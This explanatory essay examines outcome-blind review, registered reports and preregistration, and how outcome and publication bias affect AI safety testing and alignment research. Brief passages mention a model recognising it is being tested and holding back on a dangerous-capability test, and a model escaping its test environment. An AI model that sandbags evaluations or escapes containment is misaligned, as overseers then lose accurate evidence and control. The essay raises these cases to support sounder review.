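# Outcome-blind review of AI safety decisions and research

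## What it means to judge work before its results are known

Outcome-blind review means judging a study, a safety argument or a decision rule on its design, before any reviewer knows its result. Psychologists and medical researchers developed most of the methods after finding that people rate the same work differently once they know how it turned out. The idea is relevant to two kinds of AI safety work. Companies test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them, and someone has to judge whether those tests were sound. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, publish experiments on techniques for making models safer, and referees have to judge those experiments. Reviewers of both kinds of work usually know the results already.

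Suppose a company wants to find out whether its new model could help a novice produce a dangerous pathogen. Its staff write a test plan with 200 questions, one attempt at each, no search tools, and 50% correct as the level at which the company would start to worry. One reviewer sees only this plan. A second reviewer also sees the model's score, 12%. The first reviewer has little to do except ask whether one attempt is enough and why the model has no search tools when a real novice would. The second could ask the same things, but 12% is so far below 50% that the missing search tools start to seem unimportant. If the model had scored 61%, someone at the company would probably have found many faults in the test questions.

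### What a known result does to judgement

The second reviewer is open to outcome bias, which means rating the same decision as better or worse because of how it turned out. The psychologists Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, defined the bias strictly, for a judge who knows everything the decision-maker knew, plus the outcome. If the outcome still changes the judge's rating, that change is bias, because information that arrives after a decision cannot have made the decision any wiser. They distinguished this from hindsight bias, in which knowing the outcome makes people think it was more likely all along.

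They also accepted two legitimate uses of outcomes. A judge who does not know what the decision-maker knew may reasonably take a disaster as a sign of a bad decision. And someone who will face the same sort of decision again can learn the odds from what happened, as one learns about an unfamiliar deck by drawing cards from it. So the second reviewer is right to draw a conclusion about the model from the 12%, but mistaken to draw one about the search tools.

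Publication bias is the distortion that arises when some results are more likely to be published than others. The published findings then differ systematically from those of all completed studies, as Button, Bal and colleagues explain in *Preventing the ends from justifying the means* (2016). Part of the cause is that many experiments have low statistical power, meaning a small chance of detecting a real effect. Referees rightly blame the design when such a study finds nothing, but when an equally weak study finds an effect, they tend to be impressed that it showed up in so small a sample.

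In tests for dangerous abilities, by contrast, a developer usually hopes to support an inability claim, the claim that a model cannot do a given dangerous thing. The usual evidence is a set of failed attempts, which a weak test produces very easily. The strength of this evidence depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model to show the most it can do. Giving the model one attempt per question without search tools is poor elicitation.

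### What selection does to a body of results

Take 100 candidate techniques for making models safer, and suppose that 10 of them work. Researchers test each technique once. The tests have 80% power, so a technique that works passes 80 times in 100, and a 5% false-positive rate, so a useless one passes 5 times in 100. On average:

- 10 × 0.80 = 8 techniques pass and work
- 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 techniques pass and do not work

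If journals publish only positive results, a reader finds 12.5 techniques reported as successful, of which 4.5, or 36%, do not work. Colquhoun (2014), in *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values*, reached the same 36% for 1,000 tests of drug candidates. This share depends heavily on how many candidates actually work, and drops to 6% when half of them do.

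Even if journals printed all 100 results, 4.5 of the 12.5 positive ones, or 36%, would still be false. But selective publication removes the information readers need to notice this. A reader with the whole record sees that 12.5% of the tests came out positive and, knowing the power and the false-positive rate, can calculate the share of techniques that work: (0.125 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.10. A reader who sees only successes cannot calculate this share and might well guess that it is much higher.

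All this assumes honest tests with one outcome fixed in advance. Real studies also involve researcher degrees of freedom, which are defensible choices of method and analysis that a researcher can vary until a wanted result appears. *Degrees of Freedom in Planning, Running, Analyzing, and Reporting Psychological Studies* (Wicherts, Veldkamp and colleagues, 2016) lists 34 of them, including dropping an outlier and switching the outcome measure. An experiment on a language model adds others, such as the wording of the prompt, the number of samples per question, the grader and the version of the model.

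Suppose each team quietly tries five versions of its test and reports only the best. A useless technique passes unless all five tries fail, so its chance of passing is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. About 20 of the 90 useless techniques therefore pass. Nearly all of the 10 good ones pass too, since they also have five chances. The reader sees about 30 successes, two thirds of which are false.

The 23% figure is correct only if the five tries are independent, as if each drew fresh data. Five prompts run on the same questions tend to succeed or fail together, and then the true rate is between 5% and 23%. The lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists* does the same calculation for a study with four outcome measures, which gives 18.5%, and warns that researchers who look at the data before choosing their analysis can push the figure higher. This can happen without anyone cheating. If five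 laboratories each test the same useless technique once and write it up only if it passes, there is the same 23% chance that at least one of them will report that it works.

### Committing before the result exists

Preregistration is the simplest defence. Before collecting data, the researcher makes a dated, public record of the hypotheses, methods and analyses, which Syed and Frankenhuis (2025), in *Improving research on developmental psychopathology with Registered Reports*, say nobody should be able to alter afterwards. If the record names one prompt and one scoring rule, a reader can see when the paper reports another. This only works if someone compares the two, and the Center for Open Science, in *Registered Reports*, cites a finding that only one in three peer reviewers of clinical research compares the protocol with the finished manuscript. Most trial registries do not review the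 plans they hold, so a vague plan can still let a researcher try several prompts or scoring rules and choose which to report. A registered study that finds nothing may also go unpublished.

A registered report closes those gaps by moving peer review earlier. Before the results exist, referees review the study's design and a journal provisionally accepts the paper. The procedure has two stages.

At stage 1 the authors submit their question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with any pilot data. PCI Registered Reports, a review service independent of any journal, asks its reviewers whether the question is scientifically valid, whether the hypotheses are plausible, and whether the method is sound and feasible. The plan must also be detailed enough that the authors can't later adjust their methods or analysis without disclosing it. Reviewers do not consider importance or novelty. The last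 criterion is whether the study includes what the service calls outcome-neutral conditions, which check that the study could have detected anything. For the pathogen test, one such check might be to run the same questions on a model that already has the knowledge. If that model also scores 12%, the test can't detect the knowledge, so the new model's 12% is no evidence that it lacks it.

A plan that passes this review receives in-principle acceptance, which is the journal's promise to publish the report whatever it finds, provided the authors follow the plan. They then do the work and submit the finished paper at stage 2. Reviewers check that the outcome-neutral conditions held, that the hypotheses have not changed since stage 1, that the authors kept to the procedure, and that the conclusions follow from the evidence. Extra analyses are welcome under a separate heading. Chambers and Tzavella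 explain in *The past, present and future of Registered Reports* (2022) that reviewers may not reopen the argument about theory or methods after seeing the results.

Researchers don't have to foresee everything. When a later analysis depends on an earlier finding, the Center for Open Science asks them only to register a decision tree showing which analysis they will run after which finding.

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed in 1966 that editors judge research on its procedures alone, and the *European Journal of Parapsychology* was publishing registered reports by 1976. Mainstream journals began publishing them in 2013, and more than 300 now offer the format. The results published this way look very different from those in ordinary papers.

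Results-blind review is a weaker variant in which the authors know the results but the reviewers do not. It matters for AI because an experiment can finish in an afternoon, so the authors often have the result before any reviewer could read a plan. This variant protects against the reviewers' bias but not the authors'. Chambers and Tzavella point out that reviewers can no longer improve the design, and that the authors could have tried several versions of the experiment first.

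PCI Registered Reports sorts submissions into six levels by how much the authors already know about their data. At level 6 the data do not exist, while at level 1 the authors have seen the key variables and can promise only that they have not yet run the proposed analysis. For level 1 submissions, the service usually asks for stricter statistical thresholds or another countermeasure. It rejects submissions whose authors already know the result of the planned analysis.

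### Who is blind to what

Blinding means keeping a particular person ignorant of a particular fact, and it matters that both are named. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, advises against using the phrase "double blind" without defining it. It cites a survey of 200 trials described as double blind, which had blinded 18 different combinations of people. AI testing has at least five parties worth naming.

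| Who | What they do not know | Example in AI testing | What the ignorance prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | Which treatment they are getting, or that a test is under way | A volunteer does not know which version of a model is helping; the model has no cue that it is in a test | Behaviour that follows expectations |
| Assessor | Which group a case belongs to | A grader scores answers without seeing which model wrote them | Doubtful cases going to the favoured side |
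| Analyst | Which label stands for which group | A statistician works with codes in place of model names | Choosing the analysis that flatters |
| Reviewer | The result | A referee or safety board reads the plan without the score | Outcome bias |
| Developer | The test questions | The company cannot train its model on them | A score that rises while the ability stays put |

Only the fourth row describes outcome-blind review in the strict sense. The others protect the result itself. A good plan specifies which of them it uses.

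The participant's row is unusual when the participant is the model, because the model may recognise that it is probably in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently. The developer's row describes half of a double-blind AI evaluation. In the other half, the evaluator cannot see the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

*Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* describes a method called data scrambling. An independent data guardian shuffles the values so that every relation between variables disappears but each variable keeps its own distribution. The analyst then develops the whole analysis on the shuffled copy and registers it before touching the real data.

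*Experimental Design and Data Analysis Issues Contribute to Inconsistent Results*, a study of nerve-cell contacts in mice that carry a mutation for motor neurone disease, shows how much one person's knowledge can matter. An experimenter who did not know which mice carried the mutation measured no difference in the size of the contacts. When the same experimenter did know, the measurements showed a reduction of about 20%. The experimenter was unaware that colleagues were studying the effect of blinding. The 20% figure comes from one person and one measurement, so it may not hold elsewhere, but most people would have thought a measurement of size fairly safe from this kind of bias.

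### Judging a rule and making a decision

After testing a model, a company makes a deployment decision, choosing whether to make the model available, to whom, and with what safeguards. Most large developers tie this decision to capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, set in advance, that trigger stronger safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes these arrangements as if-then commitments, and records that in 2025 several developers announced either that new models had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

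The supporting document, if there is one, may be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and engineers in such industries start the document when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. An early version should therefore exist before most of the tests have run. But *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that a safety case must conclude that the system is safe enough, not just that the company tested it with the best available techniques. This requirement makes it hard to review the whole document before the results are known.

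A journal can promise to publish a sound study whatever it finds, because even a null result is informative, but no sensible company could promise to release a model whatever its tests find. By Baron and Hershey's standard, the test score belongs in the decision because it is available before the release. Someone judging the decision later should try to set aside what happened after the release, though an outsider who never learned what the company knew has some excuse for inferring carelessness from an accident.

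The decision itself depends on the results, but a reviewer can judge the decision rule, the choice of tests, and the argument from a score to a claim of safety before the score is known. Drug regulation uses a version of this approach. *Addressing researcher fraud* describes how, in a well-run trial, the company submits a detailed analysis plan to the US Food and Drug Administration for approval, finishes and checks its programs, and locks the database before anyone learns which patients had the drug. The agency still wants to see the results before it approves the drug.

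Blind review of a decision rule achieves more when the rule leaves less to later judgment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy at the time, which allowed deployment if a model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away from the existing Capability Thresholds", or if they had passed a threshold and the required safeguards were in place. A reviewer could have approved that rule blind without knowing whether a score of 12% was sufficiently far from 50%, or whether 40% was. The chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who made the final determination, would have decided that after seeing the score in the capability report.

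Safety review should not adopt the journal rule that Stage 2 reviewers may not reopen the methods. The restriction is worth accepting in a journal because it keeps out reviewers' bias. But a safety reviewer bound by it would have to accept the 12% even if the transcripts of the pathogen test showed that the model had recognised the test and held back.

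## Experiments on people who judge with and without knowing the outcome

The case for hiding results from reviewers rests largely on experiments in which judges rate versions of the same manuscript, or of the same description of a decision, that differ only in the outcome. Any consistent gap between the ratings must therefore come from the outcome.

### Decisions rated after the fact

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in 1975. According to Baron and Hershey, he gave people short scenarios, told some of them the outcome, and asked them how likely that outcome would have seemed to someone who did not know it. Their estimates were higher than the probabilities that uninformed people actually gave. Attempts to replicate the finding have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success,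 with 890 participants, and two failures. Seda and colleagues, who ran one of the failed replications in 2025, concluded that the original experiment does not replicate well.

Outcome bias has held up better. Baron and Hershey kept hindsight out of their experiments by stating the probabilities in each case, so participants didn't have to guess them. In the first experiment, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions on a scale from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. His physician went ahead with it. Students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. The average gap across all the matched pairs was 0.70 points. It might have been larger if each student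 had not rated both versions of every case, because many said they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it.

The experimenters asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but as a group they still showed the bias. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings to decisions that turned out well.

Twenty students is a very small sample. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) reports a preregistered replication of the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw one version. They rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.10 standard deviations. When the patient had made the decision, the difference was 0.77. Psychologists would call both effects large. The design may have inflated them somewhat,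 because participants had to say whether the operation had succeeded before rating anything, which drew attention to the outcome.

Most of these participants, unlike the earlier students, thought that outcomes should count. Only 44 thought they should not (the paper's discussion section reverses this), and even those 44 rated the successes 0.75 points higher than the failures. That estimate is imprecise, but it agrees with the earlier result and suggests that a safety reviewer who intends to ignore a model's test score will probably still be influenced by it. Baron and Hershey had also reminded their students to rate the quality of the thinking, but the bias remained.

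The evidence is weaker for moral judgements. A 2010 experiment suggested that people rate a decision as less ethical when chance makes it turn out badly, but the main preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm this finding.

### When a bad outcome is good evidence

The people in these experiments may have been judging sensibly, since an outcome is fair evidence about a decision when the judge lacks some of the decision-maker's information. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) raised this objection to other researchers' studies, arguing that they had failed to establish that such judgements were biased.

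An example with invented numbers shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose AI companies release 1,000 models, 300 after careless testing and 700 after careful testing. A serious incident follows 10% of the careless releases and 2% of the careful ones:

- 300 × 0.10 = 30 incidents after careless testing
- 700 × 0.02 = 14 incidents after careful testing

An outsider who knows only that a release led to an incident should conclude that its testing was probably careless, because 30 of the 44 releases with incidents (68%) were carelessly tested. Before the incident, the outsider should have put the probability of careless testing at 30%. The outcome is good evidence in this case, so the outsider would be wrong to ignore it.

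A judge who has read the complete test records, however, already knows that the testing was careful and that this release belongs to the 700. The incident shows only that it was one of the unlucky 14. A judge who gives the testing a lower mark because of the incident is showing outcome bias.

Most real reviewers are somewhere between these two. Say a reviewer has read the company's records and found nothing wrong, but allows a 5% chance that they conceal careless testing. After an incident, that chance should rise to

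(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.02) = 21%

A reviewer who stays at 5% trusts the records too much, but jumping to 60% is an overreaction. Baron and Hershey similarly wrote in 1988 that judging by outcomes is most useful where decision-makers have a motive to deceive their evaluators. A company reporting on its own product may have such a motive.

Baron and Hershey accept that some students in the bypass experiment may have distrusted what the experimenters told them. Two of their other experiments make it hard to believe that distrust is the whole explanation.

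In one experiment, forty people rated decisions between options such as a sure $200 and an 80% chance of $300. The instructions said that a fair roulette wheel settled every gamble and that the person choosing knew no more than the participant did. On a scale from 30 to −30, participants rated the decision to gamble 9.9 points higher when the gamble won. They also rated a decision *not* to take the riskier gamble 5.0 points higher when they learned it would have lost.

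In the other experiment, 111 students on Baron's own course in thinking and decision-making each imagined a fellow student choosing a deck of cards for both of them. They would each get $20 if the card drawn was red. The ordinary deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix of colours. In one version, the fellow student drew from the mystery deck, put the card back, and then switched to the ordinary deck. Switching is a mistake if the first card was red, because a red card is a reason to expect more red ones from the same deck. (If every mix of colours was equally likely at the start, the chance of a second red card is about two thirds.) Switching is right after a black card, so the student who lost had chosen better than the student who won.

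Participants reacted the other way. After wins, 13 became more willing to let the student choose for them and 1 became less willing. After losses, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. No reasonable inference about the student's judgement from the outcome would produce that pattern.

Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied to Hershey and Baron that judging by outcomes is worth studying whether or not it is a bias. He also accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. The ordinary version of this fallacy would be to argue that because careless testing causes incidents, an incident proves that the testing was careless. The probabilistic inference can be sound, as it is for the outsider who arrives at 68%, but it requires rough estimates of how common careless testing is and how often releases go wrong after careful and careless testing. Nobody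 has good figures for either in AI releases, so a vivid incident can easily influence judgments more than it should.

Results can be legitimate evidence about a test as well as about a decision. If a company's previous model had scored 40% on the pathogen test and a clearly stronger model scored 12%, a reviewer would have good reason to suspect a problem with the test, which a reviewer who had seen only the plan would not have.

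### Experienced judges

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, studied anaesthetists judging the kind of work they did themselves, which is closer to what a safety board does than students rating imaginary surgery. The researchers took 21 cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong, some with temporary injury and some with permanent injury. For each case they wrote a second version, identical except that a plausible permanent injury replaced the temporary one, or the reverse. They then divided the original and altered cases at random among 112 practising anaesthetists, who tended to judge the same care less appropriate when the injury was permanent.

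The anaesthetists' expertise evidently did not protect them from the bias, though the objection about hidden information is stronger here than in the card game. Caplan and colleagues gave them standardised case summaries, and a reader may reasonably take a permanent injury as a hint that the summary leaves something out. Some of the difference could therefore be legitimate, and the design cannot separate that part from the bias.

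According to PSNet, the patient-safety site of a US government health agency, radiologists who know what happened to a patient read the chest X-ray differently from those who do not. It advises hospitals to have an independent panel classify diagnostic mistakes by reviewing the process of care without knowing the patient's outcome. AI transcripts can be as ambiguous as X-rays. If a model stops halfway through a dangerous task, it may have been unable or unwilling to continue, and a reader who knows the final score may find one of these explanations more natural.

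People also seem to find good outcomes much more reassuring than they should. Of the 1,000 imaginary releases, 956 lead to no incident, and 270 of those (28%) followed careless testing. That is barely below the 30% for all releases, so a release without an incident is only weak evidence of careful testing. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that managers fail to learn from near misses, events in which only luck prevented a failure, because they count them as successes and then feel safer than the statistics justify. In one experiment, they showed two groups the same failure data and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. That group tended to choose the riskier option.

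At an AI company, a near miss might be a model that escapes its test environment but happens to do no damage. Staff who dismiss the escape because it did no harm have learned the wrong lesson, since it shows that the barrier failed. Hiding the outcome would help, because a reviewer who knew about the escape but not what followed would have to ask how bad it could have been.

None of these experiments used a decision to release an AI model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o release of April 2025. People who judged that release already knew that the company had withdrawn it. A committee usually makes such decisions over days or weeks, with a great deal of money at stake, and the people who review them afterwards may be colleagues or critics of those who made them. The anaesthetists and students had no comparable stake in their answers. Discussion within a committee might correct outcome bias or reinforce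 it, and experiments on individual judgements can't show which.

### Referees who saw different results

Two experiments on referees come closer to real reviewing, because the participants believed the manuscripts were real. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent a short paper to 75 guest reviewers for a journal of behaviourist psychology and received 67 reviews. The paper described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for solving puzzles makes them less interested in puzzles once the rewards stop. Behaviourists at the time firmly denied that it does. Two groups of referees saw opposite results, which Mahoney produced by swapping the labels on two curves in a graph. A third group received no results and was told that the editor would assess those separately. Two more groups received ambiguous results with a discussion that favoured one side or the other.

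The paper also contained an accidental error. It described randomly dividing eight children into groups of three, which is impossible. The scores in this table run from 0 to 6.

| What the referees saw | Rating of the methods | Recommendation | Noticed the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results that supported behaviourism | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Results that contradicted it | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
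| Mixed results, supportive discussion | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, critical discussion | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

All the referees read identical methods, but those who disliked the result rated the methods almost two points lower than those who liked it. Of the referees who disliked the result, 10 of 14 (71%) noticed the impossible number, compared with 3 of 12 (25%) of those who liked it, though both groups were small.

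The third group was in effect an outcome-blind review. Most of the other experiments compare good outcomes with bad ones and have no blind group, so they show that outcomes sway people but not how a blind judge would have done. Mahoney's blind referees gave the methods a middling rating and were as generous in their recommendations as the referees who had seen welcome results. But only 5 of the 14 noticed the error, half as many as among the referees who had seen unwelcome results. The comparison is not quite fair, because the referees who saw results also saw a table with data for 12 children, a second clue that the number was wrong. Still, it suggests that an unwelcome result makes referees look hard for mistakes, and that hiding the result removes this motive along with the motive to go easy on welcome results. A blind reviewer of a safety test may need some other reason to look hard,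 such as an explicit assignment to find faults.

Mahoney's referees also disagreed with each other about the methods, which blinding would not have fixed. They expected their ratings of the methods to agree at about 0.69, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the actual figure was 0.03.

A much larger trial, published in 2010, tested whether reviewers favour positive results over null ones. The orthopaedic surgeon Seth Leopold and his colleagues wrote two versions of a fictitious study on whether patients should have another 24 hours of antibiotics after surgery. In one version, one treatment did better, and in the other there was no difference. They randomly assigned one version to each of 238 reviewers at two orthopaedic journals, and 210 returned reviews. Of those who read the positive version, 97.3% recommended publication, compared with 80.0% of those who read the null version. Reviewers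 also scored the methods higher in the positive version, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were identical.

Leopold's team had planted the same five errors in both papers. Reviewers found an average of 0.85 in the null version and 0.41 in the positive one. The positive result roughly halved the number of errors they caught, but even those who read the null version missed more than four out of five on average.

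According to Science News' *Journal bias*, 98% of reviewers at one of the two journals recommended the positive paper and 71% recommended the null one. At the other, the figures were 97% and 90%, which is not a statistically significant difference. The reviewers had agreed to take part and knew that a test manuscript might arrive during the year, but not which one it was. That warning probably made them more careful than usual. The blogger Neuroskeptic, in *Do Peer Reviewers Prefer Significant Results?*, describes a later experiment with reviewers for a psychology conference that also suggests reviewers favor positive results.

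The orthopaedic reviewers may have had a good reason to mark down the null paper. Sloppy work can hide a real effect without showing up in the methods section, so a null result is slight evidence of sloppiness and might justify a closer search for mistakes. But the errors in the positive paper were just as serious, and surgeons would have acted on that paper.

Records of what journals publish are less clear. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed submitted manuscripts and found that those with positive results were 1.36 times as likely to be published (95% confidence interval 0.99 to 1.88). After adjustment for study quality and type, the odds ratio was 1.30. Both intervals included 1, which would mean no difference. These results are compatible with the orthopaedic trial, in which positive papers were 1.22 times as likely to get a favourable recommendation (97.3% against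 80.0%), although they are sometimes taken as evidence against reviewer bias. Researchers may also submit only their best null studies, which would make editors look fairer than they are.

For AI safety, it matters whether referees favour positive results or the results they hope for. The orthopaedic trial suggests that alignment papers reporting a successful technique would get an easier review than papers reporting a failure. Mahoney's experiment is a better guide to tests for dangerous abilities, where the hoped-for result is a null one. His referees were more lenient towards results that fitted their existing views, which suggests that a reviewer who expects a model to be safe will miss faults in a test that finds no dangerous ability.

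### AI models as reviewers

AI models now do part of this reviewing. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an estimate that AI generated 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference. The estimate comes from Pangram Labs, a company that detects AI-written text. The paper argues that models trained on a literature full of successes will also favor successes, and it proposes experiments to test this but reports no results. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an experiment in which AI reviewers judge two versions of the same paper, one with a positive finding and one with a null finding.

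*Style over Substance?* (2026) tested a related preference by rewriting 504 ICLR papers in more or less confident language and having six models review them. All six gave the less confident versions lower scores than the originals. Papers reporting null results usually hedge more than papers reporting successes, so this preference could put them at a disadvantage even if the models did not penalize null results themselves. *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of research and review, found that AI reviewers also undervalued critical work by human authors and overrated papers written by AI.

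Other failings would affect both kinds of paper. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models gave higher ratings than human reviewers did. One model, Llama, used phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews, compared with 44 of 192 human reviews. For *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025), researchers deliberately made the reasoning in papers faulty, and none of the six automatic reviewers changed its scores significantly. Hiding the results from a reviewer that can't recognise a bad argument would achieve very little, though those systems ran on models that are now old, and current ones may well do better.

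*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) provides the closest parallel to outcome bias. It tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a model's judgement of a text. Eight models rated 20 texts with and without the earlier score, and seven of them gave lower scores on average when they saw it. The researchers then tried asking one model, on one task, to reason step by step, and also tried warning it about the bias, but neither reduced the effect. Baron and Hershey's students similarly let outcomes influence their judgements despite knowing that they should not.

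Withholding the outcome from a model is much easier than withholding it from a person. A company can delete the score from a test report and give the rest to a fresh copy of the model, which won't have learned the result elsewhere. The missing experiment would also be easy to run, because one model could review both versions of a paper in separate sessions with no memory of its first answer.

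## Comparisons of research published with and without advance commitment

The referees in those experiments read invented papers. If real referees prefer positive results in the same way, and researchers know it, ordinary journals should contain more positive results than journals that accept papers before the results exist. Several groups have checked this by counting the positive results in each.

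### Registered reports and ordinary papers

The best-known count is from psychology. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared the 71 registered reports published by November 2018 with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers, found by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis". It covered only the first hypothesis in each paper and counted a result as positive if the authors concluded that their data fully or partly supported the hypothesis. Positive results appeared in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

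Coding only the first hypothesis is simple, but it may exaggerate the gap. Researchers who write up a study after seeing the results can put the successful hypothesis first, while those who submit a registered report have usually fixed the order already. The two kinds of paper also came mostly from different journals, and journals that offer registered reports may be stricter in other ways.

O'Mahony's doctoral thesis, *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature* (2023), dealt with both problems by matching each of 170 registered reports with two ordinary papers from the same journal and period, and coding every hypothesis in them. *Comparing positive rates in traditional articles and registered reports* (Tsai, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), itself a registered report, made a similar comparison for sport and exercise science, but could find only ten registered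 reports.

The oldest data come from the *European Journal of Parapsychology*, which published both kinds of paper for 17 years. *Registered reports: an early example and analysis* compares 25 registered reports from that journal with 35 other papers.

| Comparison | Measure | Registered reports | Ordinary papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues, psychology | First hypothesis supported | 44% | 96% |
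| O'Mahony, psychology and health | All hypotheses, average share supported | 46% | 78% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | First hypothesis supported | 70% | 86% |
| Tsai and colleagues, sport science | All hypotheses supported | 54% | 79% |
| *Registered reports: an early example and analysis*, parapsychology | Statistical tests significant | 8% | 28% |

The gap is in the same direction in every comparison, but its size varies a lot. The sport science figures are the least reliable. With only ten registered reports, the difference for first hypotheses could easily be due to chance (p = 0.095). The difference for all hypotheses is statistically significant, but the 41 registered hypotheses came from the same ten papers, and hypotheses in one paper tend to succeed or fail together.

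Parapsychology is a useful test case because most scientists think psychic powers don't exist. If they are right, every significant result is a false positive, and honest tests at the usual threshold should be significant about 5% of the time. The rate in the registered reports was 8.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 16.8%, which includes 5%. The rate in the ordinary papers was 28.4%, about what we would expect if researchers had tried six or seven independent versions of each test and reported only the best. Leaving failed studies unpublished could have produced the same figure. Neither the topic nor the date of the experiments explained the difference between the two rates.

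The 96% in psychology is hard to believe for another reason. Suppose that every hypothesis psychologists test is true, and that their studies have 80% power. The studies would still miss one true effect in five, so only 80% of papers could honestly report success. Getting to 96% would take hypotheses that are almost never wrong and studies that almost never miss. Counting partial support gives a little slack, since a hypothesis tested in several ways has several chances. But the registered reports need no such luck. By the calculation used earlier for alignment techniques, a 44% success rate at 80% power means that

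(0.44 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 52%

of the hypotheses were true, which is a believable record for people doing research. So something is filtering the ordinary literature, even if registered reports also differ from it in other ways.

### Whether registered reports are better papers

In 2021, Soderberg and colleagues tested whether registered reports find less because they are dull or badly designed. They asked 353 researchers to review pairs of papers in psychology and neuroscience, drawn from 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes how the reviewers scored 19 qualities: eight before they knew the results, seven afterwards, and four after finishing the paper. Registered reports scored much higher on the rigour of their methods and analysis, and ordinary papers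 did not score higher on any of the 19 qualities.

Reviewers gave registered reports and conventional papers similar ratings for novelty and creativity, and this was true even of reviewers who said they were sceptical or neutral about the format, according to The Publication Plan's *Are registered reports living up to expectations* (2021). This is some reassurance for anyone who fears that advance review would make alignment research less original.

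The Center for Open Science, which supports the format, calls this an observational study in *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Careful researchers may be more willing to submit a plan for review. In half of the pairs, the two papers had the same lead or corresponding author or came from the same journal, which reduces this problem but does not remove it.

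O'Mahony also found that hypotheses were no easier to identify in registered reports than in ordinary papers. On average, 69% were clearly stated in registered reports, compared with 68% in ordinary papers. The ordinary papers may have looked clear because hypotheses written after the results are known can fit them very neatly. Papers with more positive findings also received more citations, even among registered reports, which journals commit to publishing whatever the results.

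In 2016 the journal *Comparative Political Studies* tried results-free review for a special issue. Authors submitted manuscripts that did not mention their findings, and referees judged the theory, the design and the planned analysis. The guest editors, Michael Findley and colleagues, concluded that referees paid much more attention to theory and design than they usually do. But the editors had trouble with null findings, because it is hard to agree before the results are in whether a null would count against the theory or only against the test. They also lacked submissions from qualitative researchers, so the method may suit experiments better than other research.

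Tests of dangerous abilities would have the same problem. The outcome-neutral conditions described earlier would help, because reviewers who approve them agree in advance on part of what a low score would mean.

### Preregistration without a promise to publish

Plain preregistration lacks the referees' advice and the guarantee of publication, and the evidence that it changes results is much weaker.

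Schäfer and Schwarz reported in 2019 that 64% of preregistered psychology papers had a positive main result, compared with 79% of other papers. The median correlation was 0.16 in the preregistered papers and 0.36 in the others. But their preregistered group included registered reports, which may account for some of the difference.

Olmo van den Akker and colleagues excluded registered reports. They took 193 preregistered psychology studies that had earned a badge or a cash prize for preregistering, and matched each with an unregistered study from the same year that cited much of the same literature. They expected fewer positive results in the preregistered group, but the rates were 69% for preregistered studies and 68% for unregistered ones. Effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies (0.29 against 0.36), but chance could explain that difference.

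Preregistration was associated with better planning. Researchers had calculated how many participants they needed in 55% of the preregistered studies and 23% of the others. The median sample was 216 people in the preregistered studies and 116 in the others.

Van den Akker and colleagues found no sign that preregistration lowers the rate of positive results (69% in preregistered studies, 68% in unregistered ones), but they could not rule out a moderate drop. For preregistered studies, they could trace each hypothesis from the plan to the paper. Unregistered studies have no plan, so they counted nearly every statistical result in the results section, probably including some that were never meant to test a hypothesis. This would lower the unregistered rate, and 68% is far below the 96% that Scheel and colleagues found by looking at first hypotheses. The estimate is also imprecise, with a 99%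 confidence interval that includes a drop from 68% to roughly 55%. Larger samples in the preregistered studies could have hidden a drop by producing more positive results, but adjusting for sample size did not change the finding.

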